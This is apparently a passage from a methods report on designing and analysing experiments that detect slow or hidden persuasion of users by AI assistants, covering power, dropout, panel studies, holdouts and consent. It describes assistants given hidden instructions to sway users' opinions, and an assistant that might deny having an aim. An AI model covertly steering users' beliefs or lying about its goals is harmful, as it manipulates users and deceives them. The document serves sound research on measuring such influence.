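The table applies the formula to an influence that moves exposed people by 0.10 SD.

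| Design | People per group at the start |
|---|---|
| Everyone exposed, no dropout, no baseline survey | 1,570 |
| Half exposed | 6,280 |
| Half exposed, 20% drop out | 7,850 |
| The same, with a baseline question that correlates at 0.5 | 5,890 |
| The same, with baseline measures that correlate at 0.85 | 2,180 |

Researchers can also reduce the extra sample size that partial exposure requires. In the canvassing experiment by Broockman and colleagues, canvassers also visited the control group, but talked about recycling. The researchers could then compare only the people in each group who opened the door. With this design, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/A instead of 1/A², where A is the share of participants exposed. When half are exposed, the sample must double instead of quadruple.

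An assistant could do something similar. The software would draft a reply under the hidden instruction in every conversation in both groups, but show it only to the treated group. Researchers would then compare the two groups, starting from each person's first conversation in which the assistant would have raised the topic. Nobody has been influenced before that point, so assignment can't have affected who reaches it.

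Broockman and colleagues combined this kind of control group with three other practices: recruiting people for online surveys from a defined list such as a voter file, surveying them before the treatment, and averaging the answers to several questions. They estimated that using all four would cut the cost of a typical canvassing study from over $1 million to about $20,000. The practices work better together. For example, about 75% of people who had answered an online baseline survey answered the next one, so canvassers wasted fewer visits on people who would not answer later surveys.

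### What the baseline surveys were worth

The main comparison in the experiment by Velez and colleagues was between 1,154 treated people and 1,412 others. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. Without any adjustment, it would be

σ × √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040 × σ

The reported standard error was 0.018. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, the baseline surveys appear to have improved precision as much as recruiting nearly five times as many people would have ((0.040/0.018)² ≈ 4.9).

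That slightly overstates the gain, because the outcome's SD was probably below 1. Velez and colleagues standardised each of the three UBI questions and then averaged them, and an average varies less than its parts. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives the variance of an average of m equally correlated measurements as (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r), where s² is the variance of each measurement and r is their correlation. If the three UBI answers correlated at 0.6, the SD of their average would be 0.86, the unadjusted standard error would be 0.034, and the gain would be about 3.6-fold. Correlations between 0.5 and 0.8 give a gain of roughly three to four times.

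Part of that gain came from knowing which side people started on. The researchers reversed the scale for people with whom the assistant argued against UBI, which made supporters' and opponents' answers comparable and so reduced their spread even before the regression.

Other outcomes in the same experiment show how much the earlier surveys improved precision. The standard error was 0.031 for trust in the platform, which participants had also rated beforehand, and 0.046 for "trying to persuade me", which had no earlier rating and a smaller comparison group. The second figure is no smaller than the unadjusted formula would give.

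The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given power. For 80% power and a two-sided test, it is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.05 SD here (2.8 × 0.018). With the one-sided test the researchers registered, it is about 0.045 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, repeating the whole experiment would give a significant result only about 60% of the time with the one-sided test, and about 47% with a two-sided test.

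### Where to put extra surveys

Ma and Wang (2023), in *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials*, extend the sample-size formula to studies with S surveys before the treatment and T surveys after it. The analysis averages each set and adjusts the second average for the first. The factor (1 − ρ²) becomes

(1 + (T − 1)·ρ_Y)/T − S·ρ_XY²/(1 + (S − 1)·ρ_X)

where ρ_X is the correlation among the earlier answers, ρ_Y the correlation among the later ones, and ρ_XY the correlation between the two sets. In an example where ρ_X and ρ_Y are 0.8 and ρ_XY is 0.6, leaving out a second survey before treatment raises the required sample by 6.7%, and leaving out a second survey afterwards raises it by 18.5%. With ten surveys in total, the best split is four before and six after.

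Averaging the later surveys can backfire for slow effects, because it works best if the effect is the same in all of them. Suppose an effect grows in equal steps over eight weekly surveys. The average effect is only 56% of the final one, and with the same correlations, a study that averages all eight surveys needs 2.3 times as many people as one that uses only the last. Putting three surveys in the final week would be better. By then the effect has had time to build, and averaging the three answers cuts the required sample by about a fifth compared with a single final survey.

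All these calculations depend on correlations that researchers must guess or estimate in advance. Answers a week apart usually resemble each other more than answers two months apart, yet common formulas assume the same correlation between any two waves. In *Panel data and experimental design*, Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020) found that this assumption tends to make short panels much larger than necessary and long ones much too small. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, David McKenzie recommends using the average correlation. When Burlig and colleagues tested that approach, it worked with one survey before treatment and one after, but not in longer panels.

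The safest source of data for choosing the sample size of an eight-week study is a pilot group that answers the study's actual questions over eight weeks with no persuasion. If there isn't time for a pilot, researchers can look for an existing panel that was asked similar questions at similar intervals. Burlig and colleagues provide a Stata package, pcpanel, that calculates a sample size from such data.

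### Adjusting for where people started

The simplest useful analysis is a regression of final answers on treatment and starting answers:

Y = a + τ·T + β·X + e

Y is a person's final answer, X is their starting answer, T is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group, and e is the part of Y that the regression doesn't explain. The estimate of τ is the intent-to-treat effect.

Many researchers instead subtract X from Y and compare the average change in each group. This fixes β at 1, which ignores regression to the mean and so overcorrects when answers are noisy. The regression estimates how much of the starting answer carries over and adjusts for only that much. The table shows how many people each analysis needs for every 100 needed to compare final answers alone, assuming the spread of answers stays the same.

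| Correlation between first and last answers | Final answers only | Change since the start | Adjusted for the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 19 |

When the correlation between starting and final answers is below 0.5, analyzing the change between them gives a less precise estimate than comparing final answers alone. In a large study, adjusting for the starting answers is at least as precise as either method.

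Velez and colleagues used a version that also let the relationship between starting and final answers differ between the groups. They centred the starting answers on their average, so τ was still the average effect across all participants. They chose the list of adjustments before collecting any outcome data, so they could not try several lists and pick the most favourable.

### Estimating growth

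A growth model uses every survey and estimates whether the groups move apart. It adds two terms for individual differences to the treatment-by-time equation introduced earlier:

Y = a + b·T + c·s + g·(T × s) + u + v·s + e

Here s is the number of weeks since the first survey after treatment began, and g is still the treated group's extra change over time. Each person also has their own starting level, u, and their own rate of change, v. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines group averages with variation between people.

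Kirk and colleagues included the term v, while Ibrahim and colleagues left it out. Omitting it can make false positives more common. Suppose 500 people per group answer eight weekly surveys on a 100-point scale. Each answer has random noise with an SD of 10 points, and individual rates of change have an SD of 2 points a week. The true standard error of g is 0.16 points a week, but the estimate from a model without v would be about 0.11. With that model, roughly 18% of studies would show significant growth when the treatment had no effect, instead of the intended 5%.

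With v included, this hypothetical study could reliably detect a gap that widens by about 0.45 points a week, or about 3 points between the first and last surveys.

A straight line suits an effect that builds steadily. If it might jump or level off, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each wave:

Y_w = a_w + τ_w·T + β_w·X + e_w

The subscript w means that every coefficient can differ from wave to wave. Letting β vary matters because starting opinions usually predict answers a week later better than they predict answers two months later. *Mixed models for repeated measures should include time-by-covariate interactions* (2021) compared three analyses in simulated trials with dropout. A model that combined the waves but kept β fixed usually had less power than a simple adjusted regression on people who finished. With β free to vary, the combined model consistently outperformed the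 simple regression.

To test for growth, researchers then subtract the earlier effect from the later one, for example τ₈ − τ₁. This difference can be as imprecise as either effect alone. In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect was significant both in the first survey and three weeks later. Between those surveys it fell by 0.072 SD, or about 40%, but the standard error of the change was 0.038, so the fall could have been due to chance. The decline was clear from five weeks after the first survey, when the effect was at least 0.089 SD smaller than at the start.

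### The effect on people who were exposed

Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by how much assignment raised exposure gives the complier effect, which was about 0.07 SD in the eight-week experiment. This calculation is valid under four assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who was assigned to which group.
- Assignment changed opinions only through the exposure being counted.
- Nobody avoided exposure because they were in the treated group while they would have had it in the comparison group.
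- One person's assignment didn't affect anyone else's opinion.

The third assumption is safe when researchers control the assistant. In the eight-week experiment, the unmodified assistant argued the relevant side of UBI with fewer than 1% of comparison participants. The fourth assumption could fail if household members share an account or discuss what the assistant told them.

The second is the hardest to satisfy in a study of repeated influence, because researchers have to choose what counts as exposure. Suppose 80% of the treated group has at least one persuasive conversation, 40% has at least five, and the intent-to-treat effect is 0.04 SD. If exposure means at least one conversation, the complier effect is 0.04 divided by 0.8, or 0.05 SD. If it means at least five, the same calculation gives 0.10 SD, but this estimate is valid only if having one to four conversations has no effect. Defining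 exposure as at least one conversation is therefore safer, although the resulting estimate is less informative about large doses.

Dividing by exposure also can't make up for a study's imprecision, because it enlarges the standard error by the same factor as the effect. In the eight-week experiment, the standard error rose from 0.018 to 0.035, and the evidence against a zero effect stayed just as weak.

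Comparing heavy and light users within the treated group can overstate the effect of dose, because heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. Suppose heavy users in the treated group finish with average support of 60 and light users with 52, while in the control group heavy users average 58 and light users 51. Then 7 of the 8 points between heavy and light treated users come from the kind of people who use the assistant a lot. The influence moved heavy users by 2 points and light users by 1. Researchers should define the two categories from use before the treatment begins, since the influence itself may change how much people use the assistant.

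### Equal dropout, unequal groups

Dropout can bias a result even when the same share of people drops out of each group, but researchers often report equal shares and conclude that they rule out this bias. In the invented example below, the persuasion has no effect on anyone, so opponents of a policy rate it 30 out of 100 and supporters rate it 70, both before and after.

| | Treated group | Control group |
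|---|---|---|
| Opponents who stayed | 340 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Supporters who stayed | 460 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Share who stayed | 80% | 80% |
| Average final rating | 53 | 50 |

Dropout can bias a study even when both groups lose the same share of participants. For example, an assistant that keeps praising a policy may annoy some of the policy's opponents into leaving the treated group, while people leave the control group because they are busy. The treated group then has fewer opponents left, so the study finds a 3-point effect that doesn't exist.

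This kind of dropout can also look like a slowly growing effect. If a few more annoyed opponents leave the treated group every week, its average rises steadily even though no one has changed their mind. Plotting the average starting opinion of the people who remain at each wave would reveal this, since that average should stay level in both groups.

Besides comparing response rates, Velez and colleagues tested whether respondents differed between groups on 20 characteristics measured beforehand. They found no significant difference (p = 0.56 for the final survey).

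They had planned to reweight the data only if such a test was significant. Plans like this are common, but *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) describes a problem with a similar practice in experiments where each person experiences several conditions. Researchers test whether one condition has affected answers in the next, then choose their method based on the result. The resulting confidence intervals are too narrow because the calculation doesn't account for the first test. That test can also miss real effects. In one example, the smallest such effect it could reliably detect was 0.34 scale points, compared with 0.20 for the treatment effect itself. Researchers can avoid having to choose by reporting results both with and without weights.

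### Weights and worst cases

Weighting lets the people who stayed represent similar people who left. Researchers estimate each person's chance of staying from their group and baseline answers, then weight those who stayed by one divided by that chance. In the example above, 68% of treated opponents and 92% of treated supporters stayed, so each opponent who stayed counts as 1.47 people and each supporter as 1.09. With these weights, the treated group's average is 50 and the false effect disappears.

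Weighting on baseline answers removes the bias completely only because starting opinion alone determined who left. If the assistant had made some opponents more hostile and those opponents had left, the ones who stayed would not represent them well, and no weighting on baseline answers could correct the bias.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and only 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction for dropout, which models who returns together with the outcome and allows unmeasured factors to influence both. The correction is most convincing when something affects whether people return but has no other connection to their answers. Researchers can create such a factor by randomly varying the number of reminders or the payment for the final survey.

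Worst-case bounds make no assumption about why people left. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people and 800 return. In the treated group, 480 of them support a policy, compared with 440 in the control group, an apparent effect of 5 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that all 200 missing treated people oppose the policy and all 200 missing control people support it. Support is then 48% in the treated group and 64% in the control group, an effect of −16 points.
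2. Assume the reverse. Support is then 68% and 44%, an effect of +24 points.
3. Report that the true effect in this sample lies between −16 and +24 points.

The distance between the bounds is the sum of the two dropout rates, here 40 points. A study would have to keep more than 95% of its participants to show that a 5-point effect is above zero in the worst case, and about 99% for a 1-point effect. With dropout as high as in *Living with AI Companions*, the bounds would be 126 points apart.

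Narrower bounds require stronger assumptions. A popular method that the economist David Lee proposed in 2009 assumes that the treatment either only discourages people from responding or only encourages them. Researchers then trim the group with the higher response rate. When the rates are equal, they trim nothing, so in the example they would get the false 3-point effect with no sign of a problem. The assumption fails there because the treatment drove some opponents away and kept some supporters who would otherwise have left.

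When an effect is small, researchers can often learn more by calculating how unusual the missing participants would have to be to cancel it. In the eight-week experiment, about 19% of participants didn't answer the final survey. If the influence had no effect on them, the overall effect would fall from 0.034 to 0.028 SD. For the overall effect to be zero, the influence would have to have moved them about 0.15 SD in the opposite direction. That seems unlikely, but possible if some of them left because the assistant irritated them.

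### Choosing a wave and calling it growth

Testing for an effect at every wave of a long study raises the risk of a false positive. If there is no effect and the waves are independent, eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Answers from the same people are correlated, which lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%.

The social media pilot shows how testing each wave separately could mislead researchers. In the four weekly surveys from week 8 to week 11, the estimated effects were 0.062, 0.067, 0.083 and 0.060 SD, and only the week 10 estimate was statistically significant. A researcher who saw only that survey might conclude that an influence surfaced in week 10. But the four estimates are similar, and all are well below the effect measured during the pilot itself. Researchers can prevent this mistake by naming one main wave before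 the study starts or by testing all the waves together.

Adding up a lasting effect across surveys is another mistake. If the treated group is 2 points ahead in each of eight weekly surveys, it has moved 2 points, not 16. The influence may have moved the group only in the first week and then kept that change from fading. A study could test this by stopping the influence halfway through for a random half of the treated group. If those people stay level with the rest of the treated group, the later exposures added nothing.

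### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result means that zero is a plausible value for the effect, but in an imprecise study large effects are plausible too. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Before the study, researchers choose a margin, m, the smallest effect they would care about. Afterwards, they run two one-sided tests to check whether the effect is below m and whether it is above −m. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m.

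In the eight-week experiment, that interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD. Hidden persuasion therefore counts as negligible with an equivalence margin of 0.10 SD, but not with a margin of 0.05. The interval also excludes zero, so with the wider margin the effect is both real and negligible. Velez and colleagues did not register a margin, and anyone who picks one now already knows what result it will give.

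Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary tests. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about 17.1/m² people per group, where m is the equivalence margin in SDs. A margin of 0.05 SD therefore requires about 6,850 per group. Adjusting for baseline measures that correlate at 0.85 with the final answers reduces this to about 1,900, before allowing for dropout. The same test works for growth, with the margin set on g or on the total growth over the study.

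Choosing the margin is harder for a slow effect, because the effect may keep growing after the study ends. In the accumulation equation, someone who retains 90% of the influence each week reaches 57% of the ceiling after eight weeks, so an effect of 0.05 SD at that point implies a ceiling of about 0.09 SD. At 98% retention, they reach only 15% of the ceiling in eight weeks, so the same effect implies a ceiling of about a third of an SD. To use an eight-week trial as reassurance about years of use, a developer would need a much smaller margin or good evidence that the influence fades quickly.

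## Following people for months or years

Few teams could afford to run a two-year trial. They can instead follow people who already use chatbots, persuade a provider to run a long experiment, or predict the long-term outcome from an early one. Only the provider's experiment both assigns people at random and measures the long-term outcome directly.

### Panels of people who chose to use chatbots

In a population panel, researchers ask the same people every few months how they use AI and what they think or feel. The researchers don't supply a chatbot, so the study can run for years and costs only as much as a survey. To estimate AI's effect, they have to assume that, after statistical adjustment, heavier and lighter users would have changed in the same way without AI. This assumption often fails because people who use chatbots more were different to begin with.

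Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely by temperament and score 70 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while the other 700 score 40. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot for company, compared with a fifth of the others, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The 290 users average 55.5 and the 710 non-users 46.3. A survey would find users about 9 points lonelier, and so would a second survey a year later.

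With only one wave, researchers can do little about this. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) relates generative AI use to attitudes towards AI in a single wave of a Pew Research Center panel, and describes the result as non-causal, since people's attitudes may have led them to use AI in the first place. With more waves, researchers can compare each person with themselves. The fixed-effects model does this:

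L = a + m + β·C + e

L is a person's loneliness at one wave, a is that person's constant level, m is any change shared by everyone at that wave, and C is chatbot use. Temperament is part of a, so in the example the estimate of β is correctly zero. The estimate comes only from people whose use changes.

A model that compares changes in people's scores fails when something else changes at the same time as their chatbot use. Suppose that at the first wave, none of 1,000 people use a chatbot and all score 40 for loneliness. Then 100 of them go through a breakup, which raises their score to 60. Half of those 100 start using a chatbot, as do 90 of the other 900. Loneliness rises by an average of 7.1 points among people who started and 1.2 among people who didn't, so the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect is about 6 points, even though breakups caused the whole rise.

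Fixed-effects models also handle slow effects badly. If two years of use made someone lonelier before the first wave, the model counts that added loneliness as part of their constant level. If the loneliness lingers after they quit, they are as lonely in their months without the chatbot as in their months with it, and the estimate shrinks towards zero.

### Which came first?

Cross-lagged models use the order of events. They estimate two equations together:

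L_t = a·L_(t−1) + β·C_(t−1) + e

C_t = c·C_(t−1) + δ·L_(t−1) + e

Here β measures whether use predicts later loneliness among people who were equally lonely before, and δ measures whether loneliness predicts later use. One earlier answer is a poor measure of temperament, so a significant β doesn't by itself show that chatbots make people lonelier, though researchers often read it as evidence that they do. If half the variation in loneliness scores in the first example is noise, adjusting for the previous score reduces the false effect only from 9.2 points to 4.8.

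The random-intercept version gives each person a long-run average for loneliness and another for use, then applies the equations to departures from those averages. It estimates whether people who use a chatbot more than usual are lonelier than usual at the next wave. This removes the false effect of temperament, but it needs at least three waves. It doesn't remove the effect of a breakup if loneliness keeps rising for months afterwards, and it can miss an effect that takes much longer to appear than the gap between waves.

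Another problem arises if past influence changes later use, as in the attachment loop described earlier. Suppose using a chatbot in January makes someone lonelier by March, and the loneliness makes them use it more in April. If researchers adjust for loneliness in March, they remove part of the effect of January's use, but if they don't, they attribute loneliness that was already there to April's use.

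Marginal structural models avoid this by weighting people instead of adjusting for March in the outcome equation. The weights work like those for dropout, but depend on how likely each person was, given their history, to use the chatbot as they did at each wave. If 80% of people who were lonely in March used it in April, each of those users counts as 1.25 people and each lonely non-user counts as 5. Researchers multiply each person's weights across waves, then compare people with different histories of use.

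The method assumes that the survey measured, at every wave, everything that influences both use and the outcome. Its estimates also become unstable when some histories are rare. In this example, a lonely person who stays away from chatbots for three waves would count as 125 people, so a few unusual participants could decide the result.

Researchers can rarely check observational methods against the truth, but a 21-month experiment by the radio service Pandora on how many adverts listeners heard made this possible. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that observational methods, including fixed effects with detailed controls, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect. Some estimates got the direction of the effect wrong.

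### What the chatbot panels have found

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at each wave.

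When people's social use of chatbots rose, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later on a single-question measure. Use did not predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling isolated or poorly connected predicted more chatbot use on both measures, so the evidence is stronger that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier. Scores on the broader measure were also more stable, which leaves less change for any statistical model to explain.

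Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and other major events to account for them. This helps in the breakup example, but not with a gradual falling-out with friends that no question covers. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, surveyed them only twice. It reports that sustained use is associated with lower wellbeing, but use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later. The reported link depends on later use. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and those who did so at the end reported lower wellbeing in that same survey. Unhappiness could equally have led them to use it more. The same objection applies to the finding that heavier users spent less time with other people.

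By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of companion chatbot use with no chatbot use and found no overall effect on social health. With 183 people split evenly, the margin of error would be about 0.3 SD before any adjustment for starting answers, so the result is consistent with either a modest harm or a modest benefit. None of these studies measured persuasion.

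### A correlation inside a randomised trial

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, of MIT and OpenAI, shows how self-selection can return after randomisation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

People most often repeat the finding that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked longer, so this finding has the same weakness as a panel study.

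Random assignment also allows comparisons between types of conversation and between voice and text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to leave people somewhat less lonely and dependent than text, though these advantages shrank among heavy users. That last finding again depends on how long participants chose to use the chatbot, and people who talk to it for a long time may differ from people who type for a long time.

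Even the comparisons between chatbots are less reliable than they look, because the analysis adjusts for time spent, and people used the expressive voice for longer than text. Suppose the voice adds two minutes to everyone's use and has no effect on loneliness. Someone who talks to it for six minutes would have typed for four. Adjusting for time compares that person with people who type for six minutes, who are naturally heavier users. If heavier users are lonelier, the voice will seem to protect people from loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces this bias but may not remove it.

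The simplest remedy is to compare the assigned groups without adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That gives the total effect of each chatbot, including any effect of holding people's attention for longer. To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would have to assign it, for example by limiting some people to five minutes a day and others to 30.

### Adding the conversations themselves

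Panels usually rely on people's memory of how much they used AI, and people estimate this badly. Donated chat logs record the date and length of every conversation and what the assistant wrote. They also cover past use, so a study that starts today can obtain two years of exposure records within a week.

In Europe, people can request their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website that guided people through requesting their ChatGPT history, then had them upload it and take a survey. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a browser extension that exported people's Character.AI conversations and let them remove sensitive passages before sharing the rest.

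The method assumes that donors resemble other users and that the logs are reasonably complete. In the Character.AI study, 237 people donated their logs. People who had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single were more likely to donate, while people with higher wellbeing were less likely to. An unadjusted analysis would therefore overrepresent unhappy people who confide in chatbots, which is a serious problem when testing whether confiding in them lowers wellbeing. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, as *Living with AI Companions* did for dropout.

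Donors do not always differ so much from non-donors. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day among donors and 0.259 among non-donors. Both groups came from an already selected pool of established users, however, so the comparison can't show how that pool differs from everyone else.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of them referred by journalists. It excluded logs without evidence of delusions. Researchers can use logs selected this way to study how a harmful conversation develops over months, but not to estimate how often that happens.

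Logs don't reliably show what someone believed before the influence began. It would be better to recruit donors from an existing panel whose members have already reported their opinions for several years. Researchers could then match each shift in opinion to the conversations that preceded it, though people would still have chosen which conversations to have.

### Keeping some users on another version

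A provider can avoid self-selection by withholding a change from a random group of users, which online platforms call a holdout. When it launches a new model or feature, the provider might keep 1% of users on the old version for a year and survey both groups from time to time.

Holdouts are attractive because of their scale. If a provider with 100 million users held out 1% of them, and 5% of that group answered a survey, it would have 50,000 answers. Comparing these with 50,000 answers from other users would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD, about half the effect of hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

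Social media companies have used this method to find effects that a short test would have got wrong. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook holdout group whose posts were ranked using fewer signals of content quality, such as those that detect clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

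Such reversals seem unusual. Most experts at the workshop thought that short and long experiments typically find effects in the same direction, and that reversals are overrepresented in published examples because they make better stories. Changes in size are more common. In the Pandora experiment, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. All of this evidence concerns clicks, visits and revenue, and people's beliefs may change differently over time.

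For a chatbot, the hard part is deciding what the held-out group should use. An old model differs from a new one in accuracy, speed and tone as well as in how it influences people, so it would be hard to tell which of these caused a difference in opinions. A version of the current model with only the suspected behaviour removed would isolate that behaviour better. The provider would have to update both versions together, or they would come to differ in other ways.

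The comparison assumes that people stay in their group. Someone stuck with an outdated assistant may open a second account or switch to a competitor, and the heaviest users are probably the most likely to do so. Sigerson and colleagues add that in many long experiments, the thing being tested changes along the way. If a provider changes its product every two weeks, the difference after a year reflects about 26 changes, and no one can tell which of them mattered.

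### Two long experiments on social media feeds

Outside researchers can sometimes run a long experiment without the platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of five alternative ranking systems or to the ordinary feed for about six months around the 2024 presidential election. Four of the systems aimed to reduce hostility between the parties, and the fifth added news.

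Taken together, the new feeds reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on X narrowed this gap by 2.1 points in ten days. The two studies changed feeds in different ways, but comparing them provides no evidence that six months of exposure has a larger effect than ten days.

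The researchers think they probably measured the effect after it had stabilized, since users generally adjust to a changed algorithm within about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience with how people respond to platforms, and it may not apply to how long people take to change their minds. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

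The second experiment was shorter, but its result matters more for designing chatbot studies. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on those views.

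The second estimate's 95% range, about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, rules out a full reversal, which would have required −0.12 SD. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and people who later left it kept seeing posts from the accounts they had followed. But participants had picked their original feed themselves, so the two groups may also differ in how easily a feed influences them.

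Taking an assistant away from established users, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks, resembles switching the algorithm off. If the assistant has already changed which sources people trust or which questions they bother to ask a friend, those changes may remain after it is removed. The study could then find no effect even if the assistant's earlier influence was large. Researchers are more likely to detect the influence if they randomise people before those people start using an assistant, or when a new feature such as memory first becomes available.

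A browser extension could also be used with chatbots, since software could alter a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Like the extension Stray and colleagues used, it would miss activity on phones. The dose would be harder to reproduce, because a feed can show political posts at every visit without being asked, whereas a cautious assistant has to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation.

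### Predicting the distant outcome from an early one

If nobody can wait two years, researchers can try to predict the result from what they observe in two months. The surrogate index combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome:

1. Find data on people whose early measures and later outcome are both known, such as an old panel.
2. Fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early measures and people's background.
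3. Run a short randomised trial and use the model to predict each participant's later outcome.
4. Compare the average prediction in the treated and control groups.

Suppose that in a panel, each extra point of reliance on an assistant at two months predicts 0.4 points less contact with human advisers at two years. If a trial raised reliance by 5 points, we would then predict 2 points less contact at two years.

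*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the standard method. First, assignment in the short trial must be random, at least among people with the same background. Second, the early measures must capture everything about the treatment that affects the later outcome. Third, the relationship between those measures and the later outcome must be the same in the trial as in the older data.

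Random assignment is easy to arrange, but the second assumption fits slow effects poorly. If an assistant builds trust for a year before it recommends anything, opinions will not have changed at two months, and the index will predict no effect. Researchers would have to guess the mechanism correctly in advance and include trust among the early measures. Sigerson and colleagues add that when a change to a product is permanent, the treatment continues after the short trial ends, so it can later affect people in ways that no early measure could have recorded.

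The older data can also be misleading. People who rely on an assistant early on may already have had few friends to consult, in which case the 0.4 in the example partly reflects that difference. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, hidden differences of this kind lead researchers to overestimate the long-term effect. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure and worsens the later outcome. The confidence interval doesn't account for these hidden differences because it covers only sampling error, and it is often narrower than the interval from a real long-term experiment.

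The index has done well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on it were indistinguishable, after the first month, from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Predicting revenue in this way is easier than predicting a slow change in belief, because the early months' revenue is part of the total. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighed the loss of reliability. A safety team checking for manipulation has less room for error than a company choosing between page layouts, because the cases that the index misses may be the slow ones it was meant to find.

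Using the index as a target can also make it a worse predictor. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. A developer that trained its assistant to lower users' reported reliance could make that measure unreliable in the same way.

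The experts at the workshop preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments, where random assignment caused the change in the early measure. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index. The experiments should also test similar changes, since a relationship learned from changes to notifications may not hold for changes to ranking. An index built from trust, reliance and certainty would need at least three long chatbot experiments, and many more for a precise estimate.

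## Protecting participants without spoiling the test

Researchers normally have to tell people what a study involves and get their agreement before they join, which is called informed consent. This is difficult when the study is about hidden influence. A consent form that says the assistant will argue against universal basic income reveals the influence, but if the form leaves that out, participants haven't knowingly agreed to it. Most researchers tell participants part of the truth beforehand and the rest afterwards, but even a partial warning can change the result.

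### How much a consent form gives away

Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, without naming the topic. Costello and colleagues warned that information in their experiments might not be accurate. The consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, listed "mild persuasive language" among the risks and added that the researchers would "not describe all study details up front". Someone who objects to being manipulated can't tell from such wording that the chatbot will have a hidden aim.

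Researchers can also withhold a single fact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people agreed to take part without learning whether each conversation partner was a human or an AI.

In a long study, participants have months to ask the assistant about its aims. In simulated conversations run by Velez and colleagues, the default model kept its instructions confidential when asked. A consent form that mentions possible persuasion arguably covers an assistant that declines to discuss its instructions, but it doesn't cover one that denies having an aim. Researchers should therefore decide before launch how the assistant will answer, and have the control group's assistant answer the same way.

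### Limiting the harm along the way

A low-stakes topic reduces the damage if the influence works. *The Hidden Puppet Master* used fictional everyday scenarios, so participants weren't given bad advice about their own lives. But people may be more careful, or more easily frightened, when their own savings are at stake. Velez and colleagues chose a real policy but argued against each person's existing view, opposing the policy with 903 people and supporting it with 519. Influence in the two directions partly cancelled out across the group, though not for any individual.

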